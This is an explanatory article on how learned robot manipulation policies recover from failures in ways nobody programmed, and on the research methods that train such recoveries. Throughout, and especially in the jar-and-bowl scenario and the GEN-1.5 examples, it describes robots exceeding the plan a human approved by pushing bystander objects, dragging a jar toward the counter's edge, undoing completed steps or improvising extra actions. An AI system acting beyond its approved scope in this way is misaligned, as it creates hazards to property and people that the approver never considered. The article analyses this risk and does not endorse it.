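# Unscripted failure recovery by learned robot manipulation policies, and when it creates hazards

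## What is an unscripted recovery, and what did the human approve?

In an unscripted failure recovery, a robot fails at an action and then gets the task back on course with motions that nobody programmed as a routine. For example, it might miss a cup and reach again, or drop a box and pick it up from where it landed. This occurs in robot arms, and in wheeled or humanoid robots with arms, that run on trained models instead of hand-written motion programs. Engineers mostly welcome it, because a robot that stops after every slip isn't very useful. But a person may have approved the robot's plan beforehand, and that plan included neither the failure nor the recovery.

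The trained model, called a policy, turns camera images and the robot's state into motion commands. Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which build on a model of images and text, so they also take instructions in words. Their training data are mostly demonstrations, which are recordings of a human steering the robot through the task.

### The control loop

A policy runs in a loop. It uses camera images and the instruction to compute a short sequence of motion commands, called an action chunk. The robot executes some or all of the chunk, and the cameras supply new images for the next one. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a chunk by its size K, the number of actions one computation yields, and its execution horizon H, the number the robot performs before it switches to a newer chunk. In the paper's illustration, K is 10 and H is 5, so the robot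 discards half of every chunk. Computing many actions together keeps the motion consistent, and discarding the later ones lets new images correct it sooner. The computation takes time, during which the robot either holds still or carries on with the previous chunk.

New images do not change the commands while a chunk runs, but the gap is short. *LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used simulated robots that executed eight actions at twenty per second, or 0.4 seconds of motion, before the next computation. *Pixel* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheeled humanoid of the same name that the team built at Carnegie Mellon University. It computes 50 steps at a time, or about one second of motion, and starts on the next chunk before the current one runs out.

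Nothing in this loop marks a failure. Pixel's policy computes each chunk from the current images of three cameras, the instruction, and the few commands already in the queue. These inputs include no record of a grasp that missed two seconds ago. If the gripper comes up empty, the next images show an empty gripper and an object still on the table, and the policy computes a chunk for that scene as it would for any other, without switching into a recovery mode. The robot may reach for the object again, or it may do something useless. In *LIBERO-Recover*, Liu and colleagues show a rollout (a single run of a policy from start to success, failure or timeout) in which the robot missed a black bowl and then moved its empty gripper to the plate where the bowl belonged.

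The same team gives a usable definition of a failure state. The robot's own action must have caused the state, the goal must be unmet, continuing the current motion must no longer be enough to meet it, and some further sequence of actions must still be able to complete the task. A shattered jar fails the last condition. An object that has shifted a little does not count either if the policy can go on handling it as before. A recovery is any behaviour after a failure state that may bring the task back on course, whether or not it succeeds.

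### What the human approves

Longer jobs need something above the loop, and a common arrangement has two levels. A planner, usually a vision-language model, splits a request into subgoals, which are steps of the plan stated as results to reach. The policy then produces the motion. *τ0-VLA* (2026) describes the high level as determining which subtask is currently appropriate and the low level as determining how to execute it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes two well-known versions. Hi Robot uses a vision-language model to pass steps in words to a learned policy, while π0.5 does both jobs in one model, first predicting a subtask such as "pick up the plate" and then the action chunks for it. Subgoals expressed in words have the advantage that a person can read and correct them.

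Pixel uses that advantage to ask for consent. The user states a request, and a vision-language model picks skills from a fixed library and puts them in order. If any part of the request falls outside the library, the planner rejects the whole request. Otherwise the system presents the plan, and the robot does not begin until the user confirms it. Tao and colleagues print the library, so readers can easily inspect what the user confirms. Each entry has a description, a fixed instruction for the policy, and criteria for judging from camera images whether the step is complete. For one skill, the instruction is "Put the vacuum back", and the criterion is that the vacuum is visibly back in storage. The entry has no field for the arm's path, the grip, the force, or the objects to leave alone, and it includes nothing about what should happen if the vacuum falls over.

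After the confirmation, the user can still pause, stop or revise the plan at any time, and the vision-language model compares recent images with the completion criteria. If progress repeatedly stalls, or if the model detects an unsafe condition, the robot pauses and asks for help. However, these checks nominally happen every six seconds, which is long enough for several chunks. A robot could miss an object, knock it over and try again between checks.

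Other safeguards sit above and below the policy. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), another survey, describes planners that test a plan before execution. One of them, GAVEL, verifies and repairs candidate plans against a graph model of the world. This kind of check covers the steps in the plan, which don't include a recovery that hasn't happened yet. Below Pixel's policy, a controller turns the commands into joint motion and steers the joints away from their limits and the robot's links away from one another. This protects the robot from damaging itself, but it doesn't protect a bowl on the counter.

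An approved plan is a list of subgoals that a human has reviewed and accepted before execution. It specifies the results and their order but leaves the motion to the policy. How far consent to a result also covers the means of reaching it is a separate question, both legally and in practice.

### Scripted and unscripted recovery

A scripted recovery is a programmed routine that a detected fault triggers. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes a clear example from the winning entry to a simulated household-robot competition. The policy often closed the gripper on empty air and then got stuck, because the demonstrations contained almost no cases of a gripper reopening after such a miss. The team added a rule that if the gripper is closed at a stage of the task where it was never closed in the demonstrations, the robot treats this as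 a failed grasp and opens it fully. Anyone can read that rule, identify its trigger and test what it does, so a safety reviewer could approve it as part of a list of such rules.

The same entry also included unscripted recoveries. After training on 50 different tasks, the robot picked up objects that had fallen, although the training data included no demonstrations of recovery. This behaviour exists only in the trained weights (the numbers that training adjusts), not in any line of code, and the team learned of it by watching the robot.

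*Zero-shot Whole-Body Manipulation with a Large-Scale Soft Robotic Torso* (2025) describes both a fixed sequence of motions for hugging and lifting a box, written by the researchers, and a policy whose training was guided by that sequence. The written sequence does not attempt a second grasp. But when the experimenters hit the box out of the robot's grasp and pushed it somewhere else, the robot running the policy opened its arms, approached the box again and lifted it. Regrasping appeared neither in the written motion nor in the reward, the score that training maximised, so a reviewer who had read both would have misunderstood what the robot does after a slip.

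An observer cannot tell from the motion alone whether a recovery was scripted. *Learning Extrinsic Dexterity with Parameterized Manipulation Primitives* (2023) describes early systems that used manually designed controllers to slide an object against a wall or to the edge of a table and grasp it there. Policies now learn the same manoeuvres.

*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is a middle case. It uses a set of named recoveries, such as "push the stuck ring down" for a ring that has caught on the tip of a peg. A monitor detects the failure and names the recovery, a program or a separate learned policy carries it out, and the monitor then checks that the scene is fit for another attempt. On the real robots, the learned policy carries out the recovery within a fixed time limit. A human could review the set of names, which would be useful but is easy to overrate. When a learned policy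 does the pushing, the name specifies the goal but not the motion, just as "Put the vacuum back" does.

### The jar and the bowl

Suppose a kitchen robot has one arm and a two-finger gripper. The counter runs along a wall, with a shelf above one end. A glass jar stands on the counter with a ceramic bowl beside it, slightly nearer the wall. The approved subgoal is "put the glass jar on the shelf". The bowl is a bystander object, meaning that the task does not require the robot to move it. Whoever approved the plan presumably pictured the robot gripping the jar, lifting it and placing it on the shelf.

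The grip slips, and the jar topples away from the bowl and comes to rest, intact, on its side near the counter's front edge. This is a failure state because the robot caused it, the jar is not on the shelf, and raising an empty gripper towards the shelf will not put it there. At least four recoveries are possible.

The robot may retry the grasp, repeating the failed action with or without adjustment. Without adjustment, the fingers close at the height where the upright jar used to be and touch nothing. If they close a few centimetres lower, a fingertip lands on the curved glass and the jar rolls back towards the bowl or over the edge. In *LIBERO-Recover*, Liu and colleagues show a policy that kept approaching a fallen orange-juice container and a fallen moka pot with grasps suited to their upright positions. A retry can also use a larger motion than the first attempt. *Contact-Guided Exploration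 for Non-Prehensile Locomanipulation with Multi-Critic RL* (2026) describes a robot that hooks objects to move them and made larger motions on later attempts after the hook had missed or slipped. Next to a bowl, a larger motion is more likely to hit something.

It may instead grip the jar lower down, with one finger on each side of the glass at counter level. This is a regrasp, a new grip on an object that the robot missed, dropped or held badly. The fingers touch the jar, probably the countertop, and perhaps the bowl if it stands where a finger needs to go. The robot lifts the jar straight up, away from the edge. But the jar hangs sideways in the gripper, so the wrist has to turn it upright before it can stand on the shelf, which swings the ends of the jar through the air.

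The third possibility is to push the jar across the counter and against the wall until it tips upright. This is a nonprehensile action, meaning that the robot moves the object without gripping it. The ceramic bowl is more or less in the way, so the glass jar may shove it along or strike it. In *Learning to Grasp the Ungraspable with Emergent Extrinsic Dexterity*, Zhou and Held (2022) trained a policy that learned a similar manoeuvre with a simple two-finger gripper. The gripper could not grasp a flat box in a bin from above, so the policy learned to push the box against the bin's wall, rotate it, and then grip it, although the reward had no term for using the wall. When they trained policies in simulation without the walls, those policies pushed the object off the table.

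Last, the robot may press on the jar from above and drag it towards itself until part of it sticks out over the counter's edge, so that a finger fits underneath. The gripper touches only the jar, so the bowl is safe. But the robot is deliberately moving a round glass jar towards the drop, and for a moment only friction and the pressure of a fingertip keep it on the counter. In *Dexterous Non-Prehensile Manipulation for Ungraspable Object via Extrinsic Dexterity*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a five-fingered robot hand to do this with large flat objects. The hand pushes the object to the table's edge, then places its thumb above the object and its other four fingers beneath.

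A recovery can also combine these options. The policy in *Uni-PNP* (2026) tips an object against the table to expose a part the gripper can reach, then grasps that part. In one rollout, the object flipped onto its opposite face before the policy regrasped it. The flip would be the main concern if the object were a glass jar.

If all goes well, each of the four ends with the jar on the shelf. A completion check like Pixel's, which tests whether the jar is visibly on the shelf, would pass them all, including the one that left the bowl chipped and against the wall.

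This raises two questions: where such behaviour comes from, and when a recovery adds a hazard that the approver never considered, such as a jar above the floor or a bowl in the way. On the first, Zhou and Held, and Wang and colleagues, gave their robots problems that called for pushing. A kitchen policy, however, may have learned only from recordings of people picking up jars without mishap, and it is not obvious why such a policy would do anything sensible with a jar on its side.

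## How do policies learn to recover from ordinary demonstrations?

Training by imitation adjusts a policy's weights to shrink the difference between its commands and those the human gave at each recorded moment. The procedure doesn't take the goal into account. If every recording shows a gripper closing neatly on an upright jar, the policy gets no guidance about a jar on its side. As one would expect, many such policies fail after their first real mistake. Those that keep going may have learned from fumbles that the operators left in the recordings, may simply be reacting to what the cameras show, or may be reusing motions from other tasks.

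### Why small errors grow

Suppose the gripper arrives a centimetre to the left of where any human operator would have put it. The camera images differ slightly from everything in the recordings, so the next chunk of commands is slightly worse, and the gripper moves further from familiar positions. After a few chunks the robot may be in an out-of-distribution state, one unlike those in its training data, where its commands are close to guesswork. Most machine learning assumes that the data a model receives in use will be like its training data. A robot can break this assumption because its own actions determine what its cameras show next.

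Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the expected number of wrong decisions that grows with the square of the task's length. In a run of T decisions, let ε be the probability of a mistake at any one decision, measured in the situations that the human demonstrator visited. In the worst case, the robot never recovers from its first mistake, and every later decision is wrong too. A first mistake at the first decision then makes T decisions wrong, one at the second makes T − 1 wrong, and so on. The expected number of wrong decisions is about ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1), which equals εT(T + 1)/2. The usual statement of the bound is the simpler and looser T²ε.

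With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the sum is about 5 wrong decisions per run, and the bound is 10. Only about one run in ten contains a mistake, but in those runs, about half the decisions are wrong on average.

If something put the robot back on course straight after each mistake, the same 100 decisions would produce an average of only Tε, or 0.1, mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, came close to this with a method called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The current policy runs, and an expert supplies the right action for each situation it reaches, including the bad ones. These answers join the training set, the policy trains again on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. The tests used a kart-racing game with a human expert and Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert.

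Training on the learner's own states brings the expected cost down to order uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a mistake is easy to repair, such as nudging a jar, u is small. A mistake that takes five decisions to repair has a u of 5, which brings the bound in the example to 0.5. If a mistake can't be repaired, such as shattering the jar, u can be as large as T, and the bound is back at 10. The meaning of ε also changes, since it now covers the unusual situations that the learner gets into, which may well be harder to handle.

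Both formulas are upper bounds. A policy trained on clean demonstrations can do much better than T²ε if it happens to recover, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it will.

The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which Larchenko and colleagues won, shows how very clean training data can make recovery harder. It supplied 200 demonstrations for each of 50 simulated household tasks, more than 1,200 hours in all, and the organisers advertised them as free of failed grasps and accidental collisions. According to Larchenko and colleagues, when an operator failed at one step of a task, the simulation went back to the start of that step. The recordings therefore covered only a narrow range of situations, and small deviations often made the policy output random actions or freeze. The tasks last 6.6 minutes on average, and the team's policy computed a new chunk about every two-thirds of a second, which makes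 roughly 600 decisions per run. With ε still at 0.001, about 45% of such runs would contain at least one mistake.

### Fumbles in the recordings

Human operators also miss grasps, and some projects keep these mistakes in their demonstrations. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations from many real settings. They found at least one recovery in 3.68% of the episodes and at least one correction in 16.58%. A recovery here means that the human returns the robot to a kind of state it had already passed through, from which it can try again, while a correction means that the human continues from the bad state and completes the step.

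DROID has about 76,000 episodes, so the sample should have contained about 760, and the percentages match 28 and 126 of them. The sample is small, and Hu and colleagues do not explain how they identified a recovery. But if it is representative, the whole collection contains about 2,800 episodes with a recovery. That is few for the range of objects and mishaps in the data, but enough that a policy could learn to back off and try again, even though the demonstrators did not intend to teach this.

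An "unscripted" recovery is one that nobody programmed, but someone may well have demonstrated it, and a developer can't rule that out without searching the recordings. When BEHAVIOR's organisers removed failed grasps during quality control, they also removed the examples of what to do after one.

### Reacting to the scene

Many policies, like Pixel's, keep no record of a missed grasp. This can lead them to retry a grasp even if no demonstration shows a retry. If the gripper closes beside the jar and then opens again above it, the scene looks like the recordings did before each successful grasp, so the policy computes the same grasp as on a first attempt.

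Diffusion Policy, a 2023 method by Chi and colleagues that produces each chunk by gradually refining random noise, gave an early example of this kind of recovery. In one test, a robot pushed a T-shaped block into an outline on a table. When an experimenter shifted the block during the final adjustments, the robot changed direction and pushed from the other side. It also came back to correct the block when the experimenter moved it after the robot had finished and was moving to its end position. These results were impressive at the time, but the tests were fairly easy because a person caused the disturbance and the shifted block still lay flat on the table, much as it had in the demonstrations.

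If reactivity is the explanation, policies should retry when the scene after a failure looks like one from before a grasp, and rarely otherwise. The rule that Larchenko and colleagues added comes close to a test of this, because it only opens a gripper that has closed on air, which turns an unfamiliar scene into a familiar one. Once the gripper was open, the team observed robust recoveries, much like those of policies whose training data include recoveries. In 39 runs across 13 tasks, the score was 2.2 times as high with the rule as without it.

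Thirty-nine runs is a small sample. The policy also had some memory, because it kept an estimate of the current stage of the task, which could move back by one stage. Even so, the simplest reading is that the robot could grasp well all along but needed a scene in which grasping was the familiar action.

The jar on its side is a worse case because no rule about the gripper makes it look like an upright jar, and the nearest match in the recordings may be a grasp at the wrong height. In *LIBERO-Recover*, some policies approached fallen containers as if they were still standing, which fits this explanation well.

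Reactivity also explains why some robots repeat a hopeless attempt. If a miss moves nothing, the next images are nearly the same, so the policy issues nearly the same commands. Policies that start each chunk of actions from random noise vary a little between attempts, which sometimes helps. Larchenko and colleagues found that this randomness worked surprisingly well when the robot had to search for something, but could also send it over the same area repeatedly.

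### Borrowing from other tasks

A policy trained on many tasks may recover from a failure in one task by using a motion it learned in another. For example, a policy that drops a spoon while loading a dishwasher may be able to pick it up because it was also trained to tidy a playroom. Training on dishwasher loading alone would rarely include objects on the floor.

Larchenko and colleagues offer the best evidence that policies can borrow recoveries from other tasks. Their 50-task policy showed many recoveries, including retrieving fallen objects, whereas policies with the same architecture showed none after training on a single task. They call this a key factor in improving the model. However, the 50-task policy rarely learned to reopen an empty gripper, the recovery the robot needed most often, and the few cases did little for overall success.

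The difference between one task and 50 is probably real, but it could have other explanations. The 50-task policy trained continuously for 15 days on eight high-end processors, and the amount of training may matter as much as variety. The team also started from π0.5, a model that its developers had already trained on other robot data, which may have contained recoveries. Training on a single task could have erased them, while training on 50 preserved them. The team presents recombination as a hypothesis, gives no count of the recoveries, and says that it lacked the budget for controlled comparisons.

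### Retries that nobody demonstrated?

Another team in the same competition made the stronger claim that its robot recovered from failures in ways that no training demonstration contained. In *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, an engineering student at the University of Toronto describes six weeks of work on a simulated humanoid. After training on 22 tasks, the robot would back away from an object it had failed to grasp, reorient itself and try again. When it hit a door frame, it adjusted its angle and tried again.

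The team's score was 1.78%. According to BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard*, the score gives partial credit for goal conditions that the robot satisfies, and the winners scored about 26%. None of the 18 entries listed there has a score of 1.78%, so the figure may come from the team's own evaluation. A robot can retry often and still score this low, so the score doesn't refute the observation, but it does suggest that the retries seldom led to a finished chore.

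The student does not describe any search of the demonstrations, which number 4,400 (200 for each of 22 tasks), far more than a small team would casually watch. The organisers' quality control and the practice of rewinding after an operator's error make the claim plausible. But the same announcement that promises no failed grasps also describes the data as having "minimal noise or trial-and-error", which leaves room for some, and it gives no count. The claim is probably roughly right, though nobody has shown it to be exact.

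Even if no operator ever tried a grasp twice, reactivity would explain much of what the team observed. Every successful pick-up in the recordings includes an approach and a grasp, so a robot with an open gripper in front of an ungrasped object needs no example of a second attempt. The backing away is harder to explain, since a robot already within reach has no obvious reason to retreat. Perhaps the miss left the robot too close or at an odd angle, and the closest match in the recordings came from a different task in which the operator was backing out of a tight space. In that case, humans would have demonstrated every part of the retry but not the full sequence.

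The student concludes that harmful behaviours could emerge without anyone predicting them, just as this helpful one did. That is a fair warning, but the team's failure to predict the behaviour does not show that it was unpredictable. Reactivity would have given them good reason to expect some retries.

The same post describes a policy that received the robot's joint positions as well as the images, and learned that it could predict the next command well by continuing whatever motion was already under way. Its error on held-out recordings was very low, but when it controlled the robot, the robot jittered in place with occasional violent jerks because the policy had never learned to start a motion. The team fixed this by hiding the joint positions during part of the training (60% of the time, on a decaying schedule), which forced the policy to rely on the images.

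The student doesn't connect this shortcut with missed grasps, but it could keep a policy from retrying them. In a clean recording, the arm always has the object when it closes its gripper and begins to rise, so it always keeps rising. A policy that relies on joint positions would therefore carry an empty gripper to the shelf, even with the jar visible on the counter. A reactive policy retries only if the images influence its next chunk of actions more than the motion in progress does.

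Updating the commands more often isn't enough either. At first the team had its policy compute new commands at every step and averaged the overlapping predictions. When it instead let the robot execute 50 commands, about two seconds of motion, before computing again, success on navigation tasks rose from roughly 30% to 100%. According to the student, a policy with no memory keeps revising its course. Halfway through a doorway, it might treat the door as closed, try to open it again and cause a collision. In that case, the reactive mechanism produces a retry when nothing has failed. Larchenko and colleagues also got lower scores when their robot executed only 10 steps of each 30-step chunk.

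### Improvisation in developers' reports

Companies now advertise unscripted behaviour. The robotics company Generalist promoted its GEN-1 model partly on its ability to improvise new moves after disruptions, according to Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026). The successor came out in August 2026, and Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* goes into more detail.

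GEN-1.5 works from the last 30 seconds of video and other input, so the account of a policy without memory does not apply to it. A user can place a recorded demonstration in that 30-second window, and the robot then attempts the task without further training. When the company supplied one demonstration of unzipping a pouch and another of taking money out of it, the robot performed the two tasks in sequence. It also regrasped objects and recovered from errors, which neither demonstration included. The robot could not have copied this behavior from the two demonstrations, but it may have copied it from the pretraining data, which come from homes, warehouses and factories and probably contain many regrasps.

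Generalist trained the model briefly on five minutes of people sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. When given a banana instead of the brush, the robot swept with the banana. When given a dustpan, it used the dustpan to lift the block and tip it into the bowl. The company searched descriptions of about 1.9 million scenes in the pretraining data for similar activities, and reports that the closest ones bore little resemblance to what the robot did. This is a more serious check than the one the Toronto student describes, although it can miss a motion that nobody described.

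In another test, a robot trained only to put a block into a bowl was given a bowl covered with a sheet of paper. It removed the paper and sometimes put it back afterwards. Models trained to place one block in one bowl sometimes went on to sort blocks by colour. Someone who had approved only putting a block in a bowl would not have approved handling the paper or sorting the blocks.

Generalist shows these behaviours in selected videos and doesn't report how often they occur. Its success rates are for whole tasks and average 59% from a single demonstration and 83% after ten small updates to the weights on five minutes of data per task. It also reports that improvisation gets stronger with fewer updates, presumably because a lightly adapted model stays closer to what it learned earlier. This matters for safety review because an engineer could change how much a robot improvises by altering a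 training setting, without changing the task or the approved plan.

### How much can anyone predict before deployment?

Training progress is usually measured by error on held-out demonstrations, which in effect estimates ε in the situations that humans visited. If those demonstrations contain no failures, this error doesn't show what the robot does after one. The Toronto team's robot jittered even though its held-out error was very low.

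The training data are a better guide. A developer can count the retries in them and can also make a rough prediction, because the policy reacts to the current scene. If the scene after a failure looks like the start of a demonstrated step, the robot will probably perform that step. It will probably try again to grasp a jar that slips from its grip and stays upright, but if the jar lands on its side, the developer can't predict which of several things the robot will do, or whether it will freeze. Even a correct prediction covers only the kind of action, not how low the fingers will go, how hard they will press, or whether they will catch the bowl.

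For details like these, the developer has to cause the failure on purpose, by repeatedly laying the jar on its side, starting the policy, and watching what happens. This works, but if 100 such rollouts include no shove towards the bowl, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The result also holds only for that kind of scene and that version of the weights. If Generalist's pattern applies to other policies, a little more training could change the robot's behaviors and make the test out of date.

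Hu and colleagues consider it unclear whether recoveries emerge systematically in VLAs, and they call for rigorous study. Until someone does that work, developers who count on retries emerging from clean data are relying on behavior that nobody can specify in advance. Larchenko and colleagues would rather collect demonstrations that start from the states in which the policy fails, and they expect that even a fairly small number of hours of them could make the policy significantly more robust.

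## What does training on demonstrated recoveries add?

In September 2025, Hu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published RaC (recovery and correction), a method for deliberately collecting such demonstrations. It made their robots better at long tasks with fairly little human data. Other teams get similar data from simulators, human hands, or retries already present in old recordings. Each method needs some test for which recoveries a policy should imitate, and that test is nearly always about the task, with little or nothing about safety.

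### Taking over from the policy

The Carnegie Mellon team first records complete, successful demonstrations and trains a policy on them. It then runs the policy while an operator watches, holding virtual-reality controllers. When a failure looks imminent, the operator presses a button and the arm follows the operator's hand. The operator moves the arm back to a state well represented in the training data and completes the current step from there, after which the episode ends. The team adds the human's part of the recording to the training set, retrains the policy and starts another round. Hanging a shirt took six rounds, and sealing a container took ten.

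The training set excludes the policy's motions before a takeover, so the policy doesn't learn to imitate its mistakes. Its complete rollouts are added only if they succeeded without help.

Hu and colleagues define the two parts of an intervention by where they end. If the operator takes over at time t, a recovery segment ends in a state like those the original demonstrations passed through before t, and a correction segment ends in a state like those from after t. For example, if the gripper has closed beside the jar, opening it and raising it above the jar is a recovery segment, because every demonstration passed through that position on the way to a grasp. Working the fingers around the jar from where they are and lifting it is a correction segment.

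This definition does not depend on the path the arm takes. An operator could raise the arm over the bowl or drag it through the bowl, and both motions would count as recovery segments if they ended in the same place.

RaC requires operators to pair every recovery segment with a correction segment, so that the policy learns both how to back up and how to make progress. It also requires them to end the episode once the intervention is over. If the robot carried on, it would reach the later steps from a state that a human had partly arranged, unlike the states it will face alone. To help operators back the robot up to the right place, the screen shows a heat map of where the grippers spent their time in the original demonstrations.

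These rules are the main difference between RaC and HG-DAgger, a 2019 method by Kelly and colleagues that adapts DAgger to human operators, who take control when the policy gets into a bad state. Without further instructions, operators mostly continue the task from the robot's current state. In the simulated task, data collected this way contained about three frames of correction for each frame of recovery, and about ten in later rounds. Under RaC's rules, the ratio of correction to recovery stayed between one and two.

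The training objective doesn't change. The policy still learns by imitation, using flow matching, a method that turns random noise into a chunk of commands in small steps. During training, a program mixes a recorded chunk A with noise x₀ to make a partly noisy chunk x_τ, where τ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mix. The network receives x_τ and the robot's observation o, and its output v should equal the difference A − x₀. Training shrinks the squared error:

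‖v(τ, o, x_τ) − (A − x₀)‖²

In this formula, a frame of an operator backing away from a bad grasp has the same weight as a frame of a clean grasp, so any improvement has to come from the choice of data.

According to the team, backing up helps because it is easier to learn than finishing the step. A hanger has to enter a collar fairly precisely, but it can hover above the shirt in many positions, most of which are good places to start again. A policy can therefore learn from little data to return to one of these positions, and each return gives it another attempt.

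That argument applies better to the shirt than to a toppled jar, because the robot has to stand the jar up before the scene is familiar again. Operators also take over as soon as the policy starts to go wrong, so they will often keep the jar from falling. The resulting data may include many near misses and few fallen jars.

Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that a recovery segment may undo progress. In the shirt task, the robot pulls the hanger back before inserting it again, which adds a few seconds. But someone who approved an ordered list of results might not expect the robot to reverse one of them, for example by taking a crooked jar back off the shelf.

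### The shirt-hanging numbers

The robot had two seven-jointed xArm-7 arms with soft grippers and three cameras. It hung shirts, snapped airtight lids onto containers and packed a burger into a takeout box. A fourth task, fitting blocks and sockets together, was simulated. Each evaluation had 60 trials on the real robot or 100 in simulation, from varied starting positions.

With five hours of data, RaC's policy hung the shirt in 47 of 60 trials (78.3%). The team compares this with 75% for ALOHA Unleashed, a 2024 Google DeepMind project that used about 89 hours of demonstrations for nearly the same task.

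I would not conclude much from the difference in success, because the 95% confidence interval around 47 out of 60 is about 66% to 87%.

 The two policies were about equally good, as far as anyone can tell.

The large difference in data has several possible causes. The laboratories used different robots and policy architectures. The 89 hours are the Carnegie Mellon team's estimate, which assumes one minute for each of 5,345 demonstrations. The Google DeepMind policy also trained on 3,313 demonstrations of a messier version of the task, which would add about 55 hours at the same rate. The five hours for RaC leave out the rollouts that its policy completed by itself, although these went into its training set and somebody had to watch them. The comparison with a third system, GR-3, is rougher still, because its 63.6% comes from the heights of bars in a published diagram and its robot also had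 to turn its base towards the clothes rack.

The comparison within one laboratory is more informative. On the same robot, RaC needed at most half as much data as ordinary full demonstrations to reach the same performance on shirt hanging, and it consistently did better than HG-DAgger. The team ran the full-demonstration baseline on only one real task because the data were so expensive to collect. Halving the data is a much smaller saving than the tenfold one in the paper's abstract, but it is easier to attribute to the recoveries. Some of the saving also comes from ending episodes early, a rule that improved results in simulation even when operators were free to advance the task as they liked.

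### Do more recoveries cause more success?

Hu and colleagues report that performance "scales linearly in the number of recovery maneuvers". They call this test-time scaling, by analogy with language models that answer better when they reason longer.

The researchers took policies from successive training rounds and counted the recoveries in every rollout that completed the whole task. They plotted each policy's average count against its success rate. Later policies averaged more recoveries per completed rollout and had higher success rates.

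This correlation does not show that extra retries cause success. Later policies have also trained on more corrections, which should make them better at inserting a hanger even without retrying. They have seen more recoveries in training too, so they should back up more often even if doing so doesn't help. The count also covers only successful rollouts, so it leaves out those in which the robot retried and still failed. A better test would stop a single policy's rollouts after zero, one, two or more recoveries and compare the success rates. The paper has no such experiment.

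Retries probably help. A robot that misses the collar, backs out and then gets the hanger in would presumably have failed otherwise. In the simulated task, RaC's successful rollouts typically lasted longest, as one would expect if many included a second attempt. Duration alone is a poor sign of recovery, though, because in one long rollout from the full-demonstration policy, the arms pressed too hard until the part went in. But the relationship between retries and success can't stay linear, because a policy that never missed would succeed every time without any recoveries. A high retry count is therefore a poor target for developers, especially if each retry puts a bowl at some risk.

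### Failures made in simulation

RaC needs a robot, an operator and a policy that is about to fail. In *FLARE*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) generate most of their recovery data in simulation instead. They observe that in clean demonstrations, the robot's pose reveals the stage of the task, so a policy can learn to rely on the pose and ignore the object. The Toronto student's policy took a similar shortcut with its joint positions.

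To break this link, the method inserts detours into the demonstrations, at the start and between steps. A random motion moves the arm off course by up to 45 degrees and half a metre, and a "bridging" motion then takes it back to where the next step begins. The policy trains on the bridging motion and the step that follows, but not on the random motion. This turns ten human demonstrations of a task into 500.

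The detours change only the robot's pose. For failures that change the scene, such as a toppled cup, the team runs the policy for hundreds of episodes and uses a multimodal language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to classify videos of the failures by whether a retry would be enough or a particular object needs resetting. Humans then demonstrate 20 resets for each such object, starting from failures that actually occurred. While the robot runs, a monitor switches it to the appropriate reset skill and back.

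On nine simulated tasks, the full method raised the success rate from 72.2%, for the underlying model π0.5, to 84.0%. Most of the gain seems to come from the detours. Zhao and colleagues tested the parts separately on four tasks, where π0.5 averaged 60.5%, adding the detours raised this to 70%, and adding the resets raised it to 73.5%. With 50 trials per task, the gain from the resets could easily be chance. On a real arm, the full method added five successes in 40 trials of stacking blocks and four in 40 trials of inserting a block.

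Resets were much harder when the robot had to reorient the object. It reset a coffee machine's lid in 84% of attempts, but a coffee pod in only 24%. A toppled pod, like the jar, has to be gripped, turned and set upright. This suggests that demonstrations alone don't make a recovery reliable if the gripper is badly suited to it.

*FailSafe* (Lin, Duan and colleagues, 2025) also creates failures in simulation, but it checks every recovery before using it. A motion planner normally takes the simulated arm through a series of correct poses. The program shifts or rotates one of these poses, or freezes the arm for a while, and keeps the case if the task then fails. It takes the difference between a pose from the failed run and one from the correct run as a candidate correction. To test the correction, it replays the task, sends the arm to the bad pose, applies the correction and continues with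 the original plan. The correction goes into the dataset only if the task then succeeds. Three tasks with cubes produced about 131,000 pairs of failures and corrections.

These data train a separate vision-language model rather than the policy itself. Every ten steps, this model takes control, checks for a failure, and moves the arm if it finds one. Adding it raised the average success rate of OpenVLA, an early VLA, from 14.7% to 37.3%, and that of the stronger OpenVLA-OFT from 90.7% to 98.7%. A separate model also has a safety advantage, because an engineer can log its interventions or turn it off without changing the policy. However, it corrects only the arm's motion, and Lin and colleagues say it can't yet handle errors in the state of an object, which would include a fallen jar.

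### Recoveries by human hand

A person can knock over a cup and pick it up again much faster by hand than by operating a robot. In *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people stage failures and fix them by hand while wearing cameras on their heads and wrists. One hour of work, including setup and discarded attempts, produced about 517 usable recoveries by hand, compared with 49 by operating a robot.

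A gripper can't copy a hand exactly, so the method transfers very little of the motion. It reduces each short stretch of a human recovery to four numbers that describe how much movement remains and how it is spread over time, but not its direction. The policy learns to predict these numbers from both human and robot recordings, and learns direction and contact only from robot recoveries. It also has a recovery gate, which estimates whether the current scene calls for a recovery and scales the four numbers' influence on the robot's commands accordingly. With the gate permanently open, success from normal starts fell from 80% to 70%, which suggests that a policy can attempt recovery too readily.

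The tests used four real tasks and began from failures such as a brush that had missed its tube. A policy trained on 50 clean demonstrations per task recovered in none of 80 rollouts. This is some evidence against the idea that a reactive policy will simply try again, but the policy was generally weak and completed only 37.5% of rollouts from normal starts. Adding 50 robot recoveries per task raised the recovery rate to 52.5%. Mixing 300 human recoveries directly into the training data raised it to 71.2%, and the full method reached 85%. With human recoveries but none from the robot, the rate was only 8.8%.

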